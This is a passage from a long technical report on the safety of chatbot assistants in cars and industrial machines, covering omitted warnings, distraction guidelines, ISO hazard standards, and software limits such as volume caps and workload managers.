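Checking each sentence of the answer for false statements wouldn't reveal the danger, because the error is a missing step. BMW's manual assistant made the same type of error, but its 20% rate doesn't show how often a chatbot would leave out this step. That probably depends on whether the chatbot has the conveyor's manual and how prominently the warning appears in it.

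Short answers suit drivers, but a system prompt that asks for them might also encourage the model to leave out warnings. The evidence is mixed. One team in Sorokin and colleagues' contest wrote questions meant to produce brief replies. With GPT-5-Chat, BMW's assistant left out warnings 35% to 38% of the time for these questions, compared with 20% or 21% for the baseline ones. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it left them out less often for these questions than for the baseline ones.

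The technician has more time than a driver to check the answer before acting on it. The conveyor has already stopped, so the technician can read the manual or ask a supervisor, although a manager who wants the line running again may discourage this. A driver who asks about a warning light on the motorway has to decide what to do while driving, and may not be able to pull over safely for several minutes. After acting on an incorrect answer, the driver may still have a few minutes to notice that the engine sounds wrong, but a technician who reaches between the rollers may have no time to correct the mistake, because a moving roller can catch a hand before they can react.

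An experienced, trained technician isolates the power out of habit, even if the chatbot leaves out that step. A new worker may not notice the omission, and Bobcat and Caterpillar both promote their assistants as a help to inexperienced operators. Few drivers have any training in repairs, so they may be just as unable to notice when advice about a fault is incomplete.

A factory or a machine cab can also be much noisier than a modern car. If noise drowns out parts of "Never open the guard before locking the switch", the technician may hear only "open the guard". Earplugs muffle the chatbot along with the machinery. A headset built into ear defenders makes the chatbot easier to hear, but its voice may then cover a colleague's shout or the alarm of a reversing truck.

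Other people are often closer to a machine than pedestrians are to a car on a main road. A stationary loader could hit someone working a metre away if its bucket moves unexpectedly. At the conveyor, a colleague could be hurt while helping to pull out the carton, or could injure the technician by pressing start.

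## What vehicle and machine safety standards cover

Carmakers and machine builders already follow written safety rules, most of them older than chatbots. Some limit how much a device may distract a driver. Others set out how engineers should identify hazards in a product and decide how much protection each one needs. Neither kind fits chatbots well, because the distraction rules mainly concern screens and buttons rather than speech, and the main safety standard for car electronics concerns faults, while a chatbot can do harm even when it is working normally.

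### Limits on looking and touching

The most detailed distraction rules are voluntary guidelines that NHTSA, the American road safety agency, issued for equipment built into new cars (NHTSA, 2013). Their principles include keeping the driver's eyes on the road most of the time, letting the driver rather than the device set the pace of a task, and allowing no task that distracts a driver more than tuning a radio by hand.

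NHTSA recommends that carmakers block some tasks while someone is driving, including typing messages, watching video, and reading web pages or emails. For most other tasks, its *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* set out a test. The testers recruit 24 people, with equal numbers of men and women in four age groups. Each person practises the task until they feel comfortable, then does it once in a simulator while following another car at 50 mph (80 km/h). An eye tracker or a camera records every glance away from the road.

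A task passes a measure if at least 21 of the 24 people stay within its limit. A person's glances must average no more than two seconds, no more than 15% of them may last longer than two seconds, and together they must total no more than 12 seconds. Researchers call this an 85% test because 21 is the smallest whole number that is at least 85% of 24. If a task fails any measure, NHTSA recommends that the carmaker block it whenever the engine or motor is on and the car is not in Park, including at a red light.

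NHTSA drew heavily on limits the car industry had already written. The looser 20-second total comes from the Driver Focus-Telematics Working Group's *Statement of Principles, Criteria and Verification Procedures on Driver Interactions* (2006). The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 26 May 2008* (2008) contains a statement of principles for in-vehicle systems, which remains in force but is not binding. It has no equivalent of the 12- or 20-second limits. Its principle is that drivers should be able to take in what a screen shows with a few brief glances, and designers have to judge how many glances are acceptable and how long each can last.

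NHTSA's guidelines cover a chatbot's buttons and text on the car's own screen, including when a phone supplies them through CarPlay or Android Auto. They do not cover a phone in a dashboard mount, or vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), such as heavy lorries. NHTSA (2016) proposed a second set of guidelines for phones and other portable devices, which would also cover only looking and touching.

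Neither set applies to speech. NHTSA's definition of reading excludes text that a device reads aloud, so a carmaker following the guidelines would keep an email about a biopsy off the screen but could let Gemini read it out. The exclusion makes sense for keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but it doesn't address news that would upset them.

One clause in NHTSA's guidelines has some bearing on startle. It recommends that devices not produce sound levels that cause distraction or are likely to mask warnings, and that drivers be able to turn the volume down to zero. It gives no decibel figure and no test. The guidelines cover a device's interface, not its performance, so they do not address wrong answers. They also exclude switching the headlights on or off, because NHTSA counts this as part of driving.

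### Why a limit on total time misfires for conversations

A limit on total glance time makes sense for a task such as choosing an address from a list, which drivers tend to finish once they start. If the task needs 20 seconds of looking, most drivers who start it will look away from the road for about 20 seconds in total. A conversation with a chatbot can last the whole journey, so its total glance time depends mostly on how long the driver wants to talk.

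In Monk and colleagues' test of Gemini Live, single questions met the 12-second criterion for total time looking at the screen, but longer conversations did not, even though drivers looked at the screen for about half as large a share of the time during conversations. That share was smaller still when drivers only followed directions, but their total still averaged more than 12 seconds because the researchers measured this task for five minutes. A longer task can therefore fail the criterion even if drivers look at the screen less per minute.

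The result also depends on what the tester counts as one task. NHTSA's test requires a task to have a fixed starting point and a definite goal. In one of its examples, choosing a restaurant and then booking a table there are two tasks, because each has its own goal. A tester could therefore fail a twenty-minute chat about where to eat, how to get there and what to order by counting it as one task, or pass it by dividing it into a dozen.

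NHTSA faced a similar difficulty with video, which it recommended blocking outright partly because a timed test can't measure an activity that could continue indefinitely. A conversation could also continue indefinitely, but it isn't meant to attract the eyes as video is, so only part of the case for blocking video applies to chatbots.

Glance limits can rank tasks in the wrong order for mental load. In Monk and colleagues' study, the most demanding task was doing sums while memorising a list of words, yet drivers doing it had the shortest glances at the screen and the longest gaps between glances, 19 seconds on average. Those two measures alone would rank it as the safest task.

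The length of a conversation still matters. NHTSA noted in 2013 that a mildly distracting task can raise crash risk as much as a more distracting one if drivers do it often or for long periods. A limit on the total time a driver looks away during one task doesn't capture this, since a driver could ask a hundred separate questions and stay under the limit each time. Measuring how much a driver looks away in a fixed period, whatever they are doing, would be more useful.

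### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, uses a measure of this kind. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 30 points, 25 of them for monitoring the driver. The monitoring system should recognise a single look away from the road of three to four seconds, or repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

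To earn full points for most kinds of distraction, the car has to warn the driver and make its safety systems more sensitive, for example by triggering a collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. Drivers in the braking experiment described earlier lost about that much time when they weren't expecting to have to brake.

A driver who glances at the screen for half a second in every ten will look away for only 1.5 seconds in any 30, however long the conversation lasts. The moving window therefore avoids the problem with a total, but it can't detect a driver who is looking straight ahead and thinking about something else. The protocol requires monitoring to keep working when the driver is talking, as it must when the driver has a short beard or wears a face mask, but it doesn't treat talking as a form of distraction.

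The other five points are for the car's controls, where Euro NCAP encourages the use of voice. To earn the points for phone calls, the car has to let the driver call a contact by voice. Similar rules apply to music and navigation. The car also needs a dedicated button for voice commands and another way of doing each of these tasks.

Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) describes how testers check this. A native speaker reads out seven phrases, such as a request for classical music or for directions to the nearest petrol station, usually in a stationary car. The test shows whether the car recognises common commands. It does not measure attention, and because it includes no open-ended questions, it would not reveal whether a chatbot swears at people or makes things up about the car.

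Euro NCAP gives points for volume and mute controls that drivers can reach without opening a menu. These controls can help a driver silence a chatbot quickly, but they can't prevent its sound from startling the driver.

Euro NCAP also does not accept voice as a way of switching the headlights on or off. But when a car has several controls for the same function, the testers assess only the one that scores best. A car with a good headlight switch can therefore earn the points even if a misheard voice command can also turn the lights off, as apparently happened in the Lynk & Co crash.

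### The missing guidelines for voice

In 2013, NHTSA planned to cover speech in a third set of guidelines. Some commenters on its draft had already urged it to deal with voice systems and mental distraction as soon as possible. Thirteen years later, as Monk and colleagues note, it has not published any guidelines for voice.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection* (2026), published in February, describes the agency's plan to test voice systems in a driving simulator. The researchers want usable results from 144 people, 24 for each of six systems: Android Auto, CarPlay, Google built-in and three produced by carmakers. Each participant will use a system they already know, in a car like the one they usually drive.

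Each person will make eight drives of about four minutes. On three drives they will do common tasks by voice, such as setting a route to a grocery store and adding a petrol station on the way, and on three more they will do the same tasks on the touchscreen. Another drive will involve a task that many of the other systems can't do by voice, such as sending an email through CarPlay. The researchers will measure glances, speed, lane position, pupil size, heart rate and responses to the DRT.

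On the last drive, an obstacle will suddenly appear, and the driver will have to brake or take other action to avoid a crash. Each driver will be randomly assigned to use either voice or the touchscreen at that moment. This may be the most useful part of the study, because it tests how people respond to a hazard rather than a buzzer. Neither the Gemini study nor the ChatGPT simulator study measured this.

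However, researchers can surprise each driver in this way only once. If the drivers happen to split evenly, 72 will be using voice and 72 the touchscreen, which should be enough to detect a fairly large difference. For any one system, the comparison will be between about 12 drivers using voice and 12 using the touchscreen, which could easily miss a difference that matters.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported the study but found weaknesses in the plan, the most serious being that NHTSA did not include a drive with no extra task. Without one, the study could show that voice is better than the touchscreen but not how much worse it is than driving with no other task. A carmaker could then advertise voice as the safer choice even if it slowed reactions a lot. Consumer Reports also noted that NHTSA's earlier research had used a standard memory task as a benchmark,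 which makes results easier to compare across studies.

Consumer Reports also asked NHTSA to have drivers rate how demanding each task was. These ratings would show whether drivers notice the load, which they mostly didn't in the Gemini study.

The remaining criticism is that the conditions are too favourable. Drivers will use familiar systems, and they must complete each task three times in practice before the measured drive. Consumer Reports pointed out that in NHTSA's earlier research, drivers often had trouble with voice systems and errors were frequent. Since Strayer and colleagues attributed much of the load from voice systems to errors, removing most of the errors could remove much of what the study is meant to measure.

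The plan's tasks are also all errands with a definite end, so even a well-run study will reveal little about a long conversation, a rude persona or bad news. Consumer Reports did not raise this limitation.

In summer 2026 NHTSA published a second notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*. The agency had received four comments and would now submit the study plan to the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve it before the researchers can collect data. NHTSA mentioned improvements in response to the comments but said they did not change its estimate of how much of people's time the study would take. If it has added a drive with no task, that drive must fit into the time already planned.

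Even with good data, NHTSA would have to decide how much cognitive load is too much. The international standard for the DRT describes how to measure it but sets no limit.

### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards that car engineers use to analyse hazards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It applies to safety-related systems installed in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that runs only on a phone, or a built-in chatbot if the carmaker concludes that nothing about it is safety-related.

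Engineers reach such a conclusion through a hazard analysis. They take one function of the car, consider how it could malfunction, and choose driving situations in which that could hurt someone. They then give each combination of malfunction and situation three scores.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often cars are in the relevant driving situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how well the driver, or other people at risk, can avoid the harm. As a guide, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

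The three scores together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. The levels come from a table, but adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, which has the strictest requirements. A total below 7 means "quality management" (QM), for which the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. If any score is zero, the hazard needs no level.

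None of these scores measures how often the fault occurs. The rating determines how much work engineers must do to make the fault rare or harmless, so they do the analysis without counting any safeguards they plan to add.

Suppose a fault makes a car play its chatbot's voice at full volume, regardless of the driver's setting. The engineers might consider this happening on a motorway at 110 km/h. The driver could jerk the wheel or fail to see the car ahead slowing down, and a crash at that speed could kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of average driving time, so exposure is E4, the highest score. Severity and exposure add up to 7, and the remaining part of the rating depends on controllability.

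The table also includes a narrower situation, in which the noise begins just as the car ahead brakes hard. If cars spend less than 1% of their driving time in that situation, exposure falls to E2.

| Controllability | Drivers who could avoid harm | Motorway driving (E4) | Car ahead braking hard (E2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | No level needed | No level needed |
| C1 | 99% or more | B | QM |
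| C2 | 90% to 99% | C | A |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D | B |

Engineers can make a reasonable case for C0. An annex to ISO 26262 lists situations that merely distract the driver as examples of "controllable in general", and training material on the standard often includes a sudden rise in radio volume among them. If the engineers accept this argument, their analysis of the loud voice ends there. This kind of reasoning is partly why carmakers often rate entertainment systems as QM or as having no safety relevance.

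The best evidence about controllability is probably the air-bag experiment, in which all 51 drivers stayed in their lane. The result supports C2 and is compatible with C1, but 51 drivers are too few to establish C1. Even with no failures in that sample, the true failure rate could be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that 99% of drivers can cope, researchers would need about 300 drivers and no failures.

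Those drivers also only had to stay in their lane. A chatbot's voice may stay loud until the driver finds the mute button, and the driver may have to brake before then.

C1 seems reasonable for motorway driving in general, and it gives level B. C3 is more plausible for the moment when the car ahead brakes hard, because a startled driver has very little time, and this also gives level B. Engineers who accept level B would have to design a safeguard to match, perhaps a separate circuit that limits the volume while the car is moving, while those who choose C0 would not have to do anything.

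Engineers could also lower the rating by dividing motorway driving into many rare situations, each with a low exposure score. ISO 26262 warns against this.

### When the system works as built

The loud voice in this example results from a fault, but when Grok insults a driver in Unhinged mode, the microphones, software and speakers are all working as their designers intended. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or behaviour that the designers did not intend, and it does not cover how well a system performs when it is working normally.

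An insult from the plain Assistant mode is harder to classify. It could be called a malfunction, because the designers presumably did not intend it, but the language model has no broken part or mistaken line of code. It produced an unlikely continuation of a text by the same process that produces its good answers. The usual methods of functional safety, such as a backup circuit that takes over when the first one fails, would do little to prevent such insults.

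ISO 21448 seems more promising. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when a system works as built but its design is insufficient or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers developed it largely for cases such as a camera system that has no fault but classifies a white lorry as sky.

Its scope clause is narrower than this definition suggests. The standard covers functions that depend on the system being aware of its surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms. The main examples are emergency braking and automated steering. A chatbot discussing football does not need to be aware of the road, so a carmaker can reasonably say that the standard does not apply. But if Tesla lets Grok operate Full Self-Driving, the engineers analysing that system would have to consider misheard requests.

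Foreseeable misuse does not bring offensive speech into scope either, because a driver who selects a rude persona from the carmaker's menu is using the product as offered. But it is foreseeable that some drivers supervising Full Self-Driving will misuse it by becoming absorbed in a conversation, as reportedly happened in CNBC's account. ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider this sort of inattention when they analyse a driver-assistance system. If the same car has a chatbot that invites drivers to talk for the whole journey, it would be hard to justify leaving the chatbot out of the analysis.

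A carmaker could also voluntarily apply the methods of ISO 21448 to a chatbot. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they know about, and test the system to find others. This is difficult with a chatbot because it can give so many different replies. If testers held 10,000 conversations and heard nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 300 dangerous ones.

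Testers would also have to decide which replies are dangerous. Chan's experiments do not help much with this, because the results for negative words were inconsistent.

The Lynk & Co crash, in which the driver lost the headlights, could fall under different standards depending on the cause. If a programmer had linked the phrase for the reading lights to the wrong command, the crash would have been due to a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. If the speech system was not accurate enough to tell two similar requests apart, the problem was closer to those that ISO 21448 covers.

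ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to systems that use AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers risks from an AI component's inadequate outputs as well as from errors in software or hardware. Engineers have to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that its training and test data suit the task, and keep checking its performance once the cars are on the road.

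These steps would help with some of the failures described earlier. For a voice system that controls the headlights, engineers would need recordings of different accents in noisy cabins and a limit on how often the system may choose the wrong command. They would also have to consider whether each new version of the model stayed within that limit. This could be difficult for a carmaker that buys access to another company's general chatbot, because the carmaker may know little about the training data and the model may change often.

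But ISO/PAS 8800 also applies only to safety-related systems. If the carmaker has already concluded that its chatbot is just entertainment, the extra requirements do not apply.

### Machines

ISO 12100 is the general standard for designing safe machinery, and it can apply to both loaders and conveyors. Designers begin by describing how people will use the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then identify the hazards and estimate the risk from each, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. If a risk is too high, they have to reduce it in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards or other protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains.

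This approach suits the first two chatbot hazards better than the car standards do, because it applies even when nothing is faulty. Designers have to foresee behaviour such as reflexes, lapses of concentration and the effects of pressure to keep a machine running. The standard's examples of hazards include mental overload, and noise that makes it harder to hear speech or warning signals. A designer who follows ISO 12100 therefore has good reason to ask what happens if an assistant starts talking while the operator is lowering a load beside a colleague.

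The fixed order in ISO 12100 also helps with unwanted actions. The designers of an assistant like Bobcat's should first consider whether a voice command needs to move the bucket at all. A message telling the operator to check for people nearby would be the last resort.

If the technician at the jammed conveyor asks a general chatbot on a phone, the conveyor's manufacturer has no control over the answer. But the manufacturer can fit a guard with a switch that cuts power to the rollers while the guard is open. A colleague at the far end could then press start without injuring the technician, even though the chatbot never mentioned isolating the power. The switch might not stop a stretched belt from moving when the carton comes free, so the technician would still need the instructions the chatbot left out.

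If the manufacturer supplies the chatbot, its answers serve the same purpose as the manual, but nobody can check them all before the machine leaves the factory. ISO 12100 sets no numerical limit on risk in general, or on how often an assistant may leave out a safety warning, as BMW's assistant did.

None of the standards described here sets a maximum for cognitive load, or for how often an assistant may give a wrong answer or leave out a warning. None includes a test of how people drive or operate a machine after hearing something surprising or upsetting. A carmaker could stay within all of NHTSA's limits, earn every Euro NCAP point for driver engagement and complete an ISO 26262 analysis without finding out how someone driving at 110 km/h reacts when a chatbot tells them they have cancer.

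## Limits set outside the model

Since the standards leave these gaps, a deployer has to set its own limits. The easiest method is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Keep answers short and never swear", but this works only when the model follows it. Ordinary software can enforce other limits whatever the model produces. It can control when and how loudly the voice plays, and block requests to the car's controls.

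| Limit | How software can enforce it | Hazard it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Capped, gradually rising volume | Adjust the sound on its way to the loudspeakers | Startle |
| No unprompted speech | Play the voice only after the driver speaks or presses a button | Surprise |
| No adult or abusive personas while moving | Load the standard persona when the car leaves Park | Upsetting speech |
| Speech with a blank screen | Send no text or pictures to the display | Looking away from the road |
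| Short replies | Stop after a set number of seconds | Cognitive load |
| Pause when the driver brakes or turns | Hold the sound until the manoeuvre is over | Load at a bad moment |
| Blocked vehicle functions | Leave them off the list of permitted actions | Unwanted actions |
| A word that always stops the voice | Detect the word in the car and mute the loudspeakers | Any harmful speech that has already begun |

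None of these limits does much to prevent wrong answers. A chatbot can give a short, quiet, polite answer that is still wrong, such as telling a driver to ignore the oil warning light.

### How well each limit works

The startle experiments provide good evidence for the volume limit. A car could keep the voice only slightly louder than the cabin noise and fade it in over the first few tenths of a second of each reply. The software has to apply the cap after the driver's volume setting, or a driver who has turned up quiet music will still get a reply at full volume. A carmaker can do this because it controls the amplifier, but a phone app controls only the signal it sends, which the car may then amplify.

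A ban on unprompted speech needs exceptions for directions, safety warnings and reminders the driver has asked for. Such a ban may also improve the timing of conversations, since Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers who start a conversation can choose an easier moment. Their experiment did not test this, because CARA also spoke first after each unpleasant event. Drivers asked for ideas for what to do when bored in traffic, but also "Do you think it's okay to honk now, CARA?"

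Disabling rude personas while the car is moving removes only the offensive speech that drivers choose. The standard persona can still say something offensive or read out an email about a biopsy. Google's *Preloaded assistants UX guidelines* for carmakers and developers recommend a setting that hides offensive words, and recommend giving access to the assistant's settings when the car is parked. If a carmaker allows access only then, a driver who first hears something offensive on the motorway has to park before turning the filter on.

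A strict ten-second limit on replies would cut off some answers just before they reached a warning. The software could instead play one part of the answer and wait for the driver to say "go on". It should wait silently, because Strayer and colleagues found that having to reply made a voice system more demanding.

A blank screen gives drivers nothing to read, but they also can't see whether the chatbot has heard them. *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants* reports a laboratory test in Belgium of coloured signals meant for the edge of the driver's vision. Eighteen of the 24 participants preferred these signals to ordinary visual feedback or no visual feedback. Their preference doesn't show that the signals made anyone safer, and a short sound could also confirm that the chatbot has heard the driver, without drawing the driver's eyes.

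Blocking functions is the most dependable limit, because it doesn't require software to interpret language. If the chatbot has no way to turn off the headlights, it can't do so after mishearing a sentence. Google's rules for car apps, *Car app quality*, similarly restrict apps that control a driver's home. While driving, people may open the garage door or switch off a thermostat with one touch, but they may not set its temperature. Some functions, such as darkening a car's sunroof, are unlikely to hurt anybody and need no block. Engadget's *Android Auto's big 2026 makeover is Gemini at its most practical* describes a Google employee asking Gemini to do this.

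The car itself should process the stop word, because a command sent to a data centre may arrive late or not at all. The software should recognise several words, since a driver in a hurry might shout "quiet" or "shut up" instead. A button on the steering wheel or joystick would also stop the chatbot, even in a noisy cab. With either control, the driver may still be startled or upset by what the chatbot said before it was stopped.

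### Choosing when to speak

A workload manager is software that estimates how demanding the driving is and plays, delays or drops each message accordingly. A simple one might check the car's sensors ten times a second. It could delay speech if the driver is braking, has turned the wheel more than 30 degrees, has an indicator on, or will reach a junction within ten seconds. With a camera facing the driver, it could also delay speech if the driver has looked away from the road for more than two seconds.

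Speed affects these decisions because a faster car covers more ground in the same time. A car ten seconds from a junction is 300 metres away at 108 km/h but only about 80 metres away at 30 km/h. Low speed alone is a poor sign that driving is easy, since a driver crawling through a car park may have children walking behind the car. In an excavator, the workload manager would need data on whether the boom or bucket is moving.

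If a driver signals to leave the motorway while the chatbot is talking about last night's football, the workload manager pauses the voice while they brake and follow the slip road. Once every condition has been clear for five seconds, it repeats the interrupted sentence from the beginning. The delay keeps the voice from stopping and starting with each tap of the brake. Directions and collision warnings play immediately. The software drops a message such as "Your exit is next" if it is no longer true.

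A more elaborate workload manager could score each condition and add up the scores. At a moderate total, it might allow "Yes, they won" but hold back a two-minute account of the match.

However, the brake signal comes only after the driver has noticed the hazard, and the conversation may already have delayed them. Forward-facing sensors and a map can give earlier notice of some hazards, but not of a child hidden behind a van. Pausing the voice also doesn't end the distraction at once. Strayer and colleagues found slower responses up to 27 seconds after people had finished using a voice system.

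In city traffic, a driver may brake or turn so often that a reply arrives in fragments. Remembering the first half of a sentence while waiting for the second adds to the driver's mental load. In town, it may be better to save the whole of a long answer until the car is parked.

### Whether passengers do the same

People often justify this kind of pause by comparing it to a passenger who stops talking on seeing a lorry pull out. Some passengers do this, but in Caird and colleagues' pooled results, talking to a passenger had no clear advantage, on average, over a phone call.

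A passenger can see the road and adapt the conversation to it, but only if they are watching and are willing to stop talking. On an ordinary journey, they may be looking at a phone, sitting behind the driver or too young to recognise a difficult junction. They may also be in the middle of an argument and want an immediate answer.

Software can be interrupted without offence, and it can monitor the brake pedal throughout the journey. But it may fail to detect a wobbling cyclist ahead or the driver's worried expression, which an attentive passenger would see. A workload manager that only matched the average passenger would not make conversation much safer.

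### Speaking during a long task

A chatbot that searches contacts, reads an email and plans a route may take most of a minute. It could work silently and report at the end, or give updates along the way, which might arrive at a bad moment. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches. Kirmayr also led the work on CAR-bench, and several of the researchers work at BMW.

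Forty-five people, recruited through a car company, sat in a full-size model of a car. Each person gave an assistant eight requests, four while only sitting there and four while also doing a simple driving task on a screen 2.7 metres ahead. Half of the requests took 26 seconds and three steps, and the others took 45 seconds and six steps. The assistant's replies were scripted so that everyone received them at the same times.

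In the silent condition, the assistant clicked, displayed "I am planning..." and said nothing for 18 or 33 seconds before giving a long answer. In the other condition, it spoke roughly every five seconds, with updates such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions finished at the same time.

| What people rated | Average change with spoken updates | Effect size |
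|---|---|---|
| Speed of the assistant, from 1 to 7 | About 1.2 points faster | 1.01 (large) |
| User experience, from -3 to +3 | About 0.15 points better | 0.54 (medium) |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | About 0.3 points higher | 0.38 (small) |
| Task load, from 0 to 100 | About 4.4 points lower | 0.26 (small) |

The effect size compares the average change with how much the ratings vary. The updates made the assistant seem much faster, although it took exactly as long.

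Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to increase task load, because they interrupted people more often. Task load fell instead, mainly because people were less frustrated, and ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly. Several people said in interviews, however, that small pieces of information were easier to absorb than one long answer. The experiment gives good evidence that updates make waiting less annoying, but does little to show that they leave more attention for driving.

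The study also did not test the quietest option, a silent wait followed by a short answer, or brief cues such as "working on it". Kirmayr and colleagues argue from earlier research that such cues would be less effective than informative updates, but a deployer trying to minimise speech would want all of these options compared.

After the tasks, participants said they would accept fewer words once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted more explanation again when a request was unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky, such as one involving email. They disagreed about whether the assistant should keep talking over music, and many wanted a way to mute it.

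The participants made these predictions after about an hour in the study, so they do not show what people do after months of use. Following them is also risky. If the assistant picks the wrong Lukas, an early update gives the driver a chance to notice before the car sets off towards the wrong town. An assistant that becomes quieter as the driver comes to trust it removes this chance just when the driver has become less likely to check.

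The driving task was to correct a steady sideways drift by clicking a mouse. The steering wheel did nothing, there was no traffic, and nobody could crash. Adding this task did not significantly raise people's ratings of load, so either the task was too easy or the ratings were not sensitive enough to detect the difference. Because all the reported outcomes were ratings, the experiment can't show whether an update delays braking or makes a driver miss a pedestrian. It also didn't test a workload manager that waits for a better moment, because the updates came at fixed times.

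### What a filter misses

A deployer can limit the volume and timing of a chatbot's speech without analysing its meaning. But limiting frightening speech requires some way to assess meaning, and a list of forbidden words is a crude one.

A filter that checks only the wording of a reply can't distinguish a real warning from a line in a story. "There's smoke coming in. Stop the car and get everyone out" could be good advice for a driver who has just described smoke coming from the dashboard, or it could be part of a horror story. If the filter blocks those words, the driver doesn't get the advice, but if it allows them, somebody listening to the story may brake on a motorway.

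The workload manager described above could make a real emergency worse. A driver with smoke in the car will probably brake, signal and turn towards the hard shoulder, and each of these actions would cause the manager to hold back advice. One solution is to let speech through whenever the driver has just asked for help. Another is to leave emergencies to the car's own warnings, which engineers can write and test in advance, but those won't help a driver who asks what to do about a choking child.

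Longer lists of forbidden phrases create similar problems. Adding "close your eyes", to catch invitations like the one from Grok's meditation mode, would also block "Don't close your eyes, pull over" for a drowsy driver. A second language model could do better by examining the whole conversation, but the limit would then depend on a model's judgement again. Telling the chatbot that it is in a car and relying on it to adjust its own speech would have the same problem.

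### Apple's and Google's rules

Apple and Google can impose limits on many makes of car at once, because they decide which phone apps may use the car's screen. Apple published its rules for conversational apps in February 2026. iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* quotes the requirement that these apps have "a primary modality of voice upon launch". According to AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys*, the apps may use at most three levels of screens, all built from Apple's templates. They may keep an audio session open only while someone is using the voice features, and they should not interrupt the radio unnecessarily.

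AppleInsider interprets the rules as favouring tasks over open-ended conversation, because the apps must respond to requests and perform actions. In practice, however, ChatGPT can discuss almost anything in CarPlay. None of these rules limits the volume, length, subject or persona of a reply.

In the developer talk *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), an Apple engineer explained that iOS 27 makes the voice screen available to every category of CarPlay app. A music or navigation app can therefore hold conversations too. The screen's text prompt and animated icon are optional, so a developer could leave it almost blank. Apple suggests using sounds to show that an app is preparing a reply.

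Google's rules are stricter about which apps can run. Its *Car app quality* page has categories for navigation, messaging and games for parked cars, but none for chatbots. Android Authority points out that other companies' chatbots therefore can't run on Android Auto even in a parked car, while Google's own Gemini can. In May, the Android Developers Blog (2026) announced that car apps would get templates for conversations later in the year.

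Some of Google's existing rules would suit chatbots well. Apps may send notifications only when relevant to the driver's needs, and media apps may not start playing unless asked. Google also excludes email apps from its messaging category because they handle long messages, but Gemini can still summarise email aloud.

Drivers have found a way around the ban on other chatbots. MovilZona's *ChatGPT en Android Auto* (2026) reported on 30 November that ChatGPT still had no Android Auto app, but that drivers could talk to it through their phone's hands-free system after changing some settings.

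### When the limits stop at the phone

A phone app may lack the information it needs to choose a good moment to speak. ChatGPT in CarPlay gets no vehicle data, so it can't pause when the driver presses the brake. A car can already signal to CarPlay that video is unavailable, and the phone then plays only the sound. Apple and carmakers could create a similar signal to hold back speech without sharing the car's speed or location.

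On a phone with no link to the car, a chatbot app could use the phone's motion sensors to detect braking and turning, and pause while they last. This would work as a crude workload manager, but the app would also pause for passengers on a bus.

Many phones have a drive mode that removes some functions and simplifies the screen. NHTSA's *Drive-Mode Design Best Practices* (2026) describes a plan to compare versions of this mode with ordinary phone screens. The agency wants results from 72 drivers aged 18 to 60 in the Phoenix area, and would recruit up to 96 to allow for dropouts and lost data.

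Half of the drivers will do tasks on a phone while driving round a test track. They will also do tasks in a stationary car while wearing occlusion glasses, which block their view at intervals to imitate looking back at the road. The other half will do tasks while driving through a course marked with cones. The researchers will record where the drivers look, how wide their pupils are and how often they blink. After receiving two comments, NHTSA announced that it would submit the plan to the Office of Management and Budget for approval.

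NHTSA's study covers phones that operate independently of the car's systems, where other limits are weakest. NHTSA also wants to learn what makes people accept and use drive mode, since it can't help drivers who leave it off. But the plan doesn't mention conversations with chatbots, so the results may show how to simplify a phone's screen but not when the phone should not speak.

Strict limits on a built-in assistant could increase the total risk if drivers switch to their phones. The real figures are unknown, but suppose the limits reduce the added risk of each minute of conversation by 30%, while a minute with an unrestricted phone adds twice the original risk because the driver also looks at it and touches it. The total risk would then be higher than before the limits if more than about 23% of conversation moved to the phone.

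In the online survey reported in *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 151 people from 28 countries strongly preferred phone-based systems such as CarPlay and Android Auto to the carmaker's own. This suggests that many drivers would find it easy to switch to their phones. It doesn't show that safety limits drive people away, because the researchers attribute the preference to a desire for consistency between devices.

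Drivers are unlikely to switch to another chatbot just because the voice gets louder gradually or they have to turn off the headlights by hand. But a driver who wants a long argument about football will notice a ten-second limit at the first reply.

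## Whether a model should know where it is running

Software around the model can keep the volume of a ghost story low and pause it at a junction, but only the model can write the story so that nobody suddenly yells "Stop the car!" The model is more likely to leave out such a line if it has some sign that the listener may be driving.

Unlike a passenger, a language model "knows" it is in a car only in the sense that something in its input or training makes replies suited to a car more likely.

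### Four things "knowing" could mean

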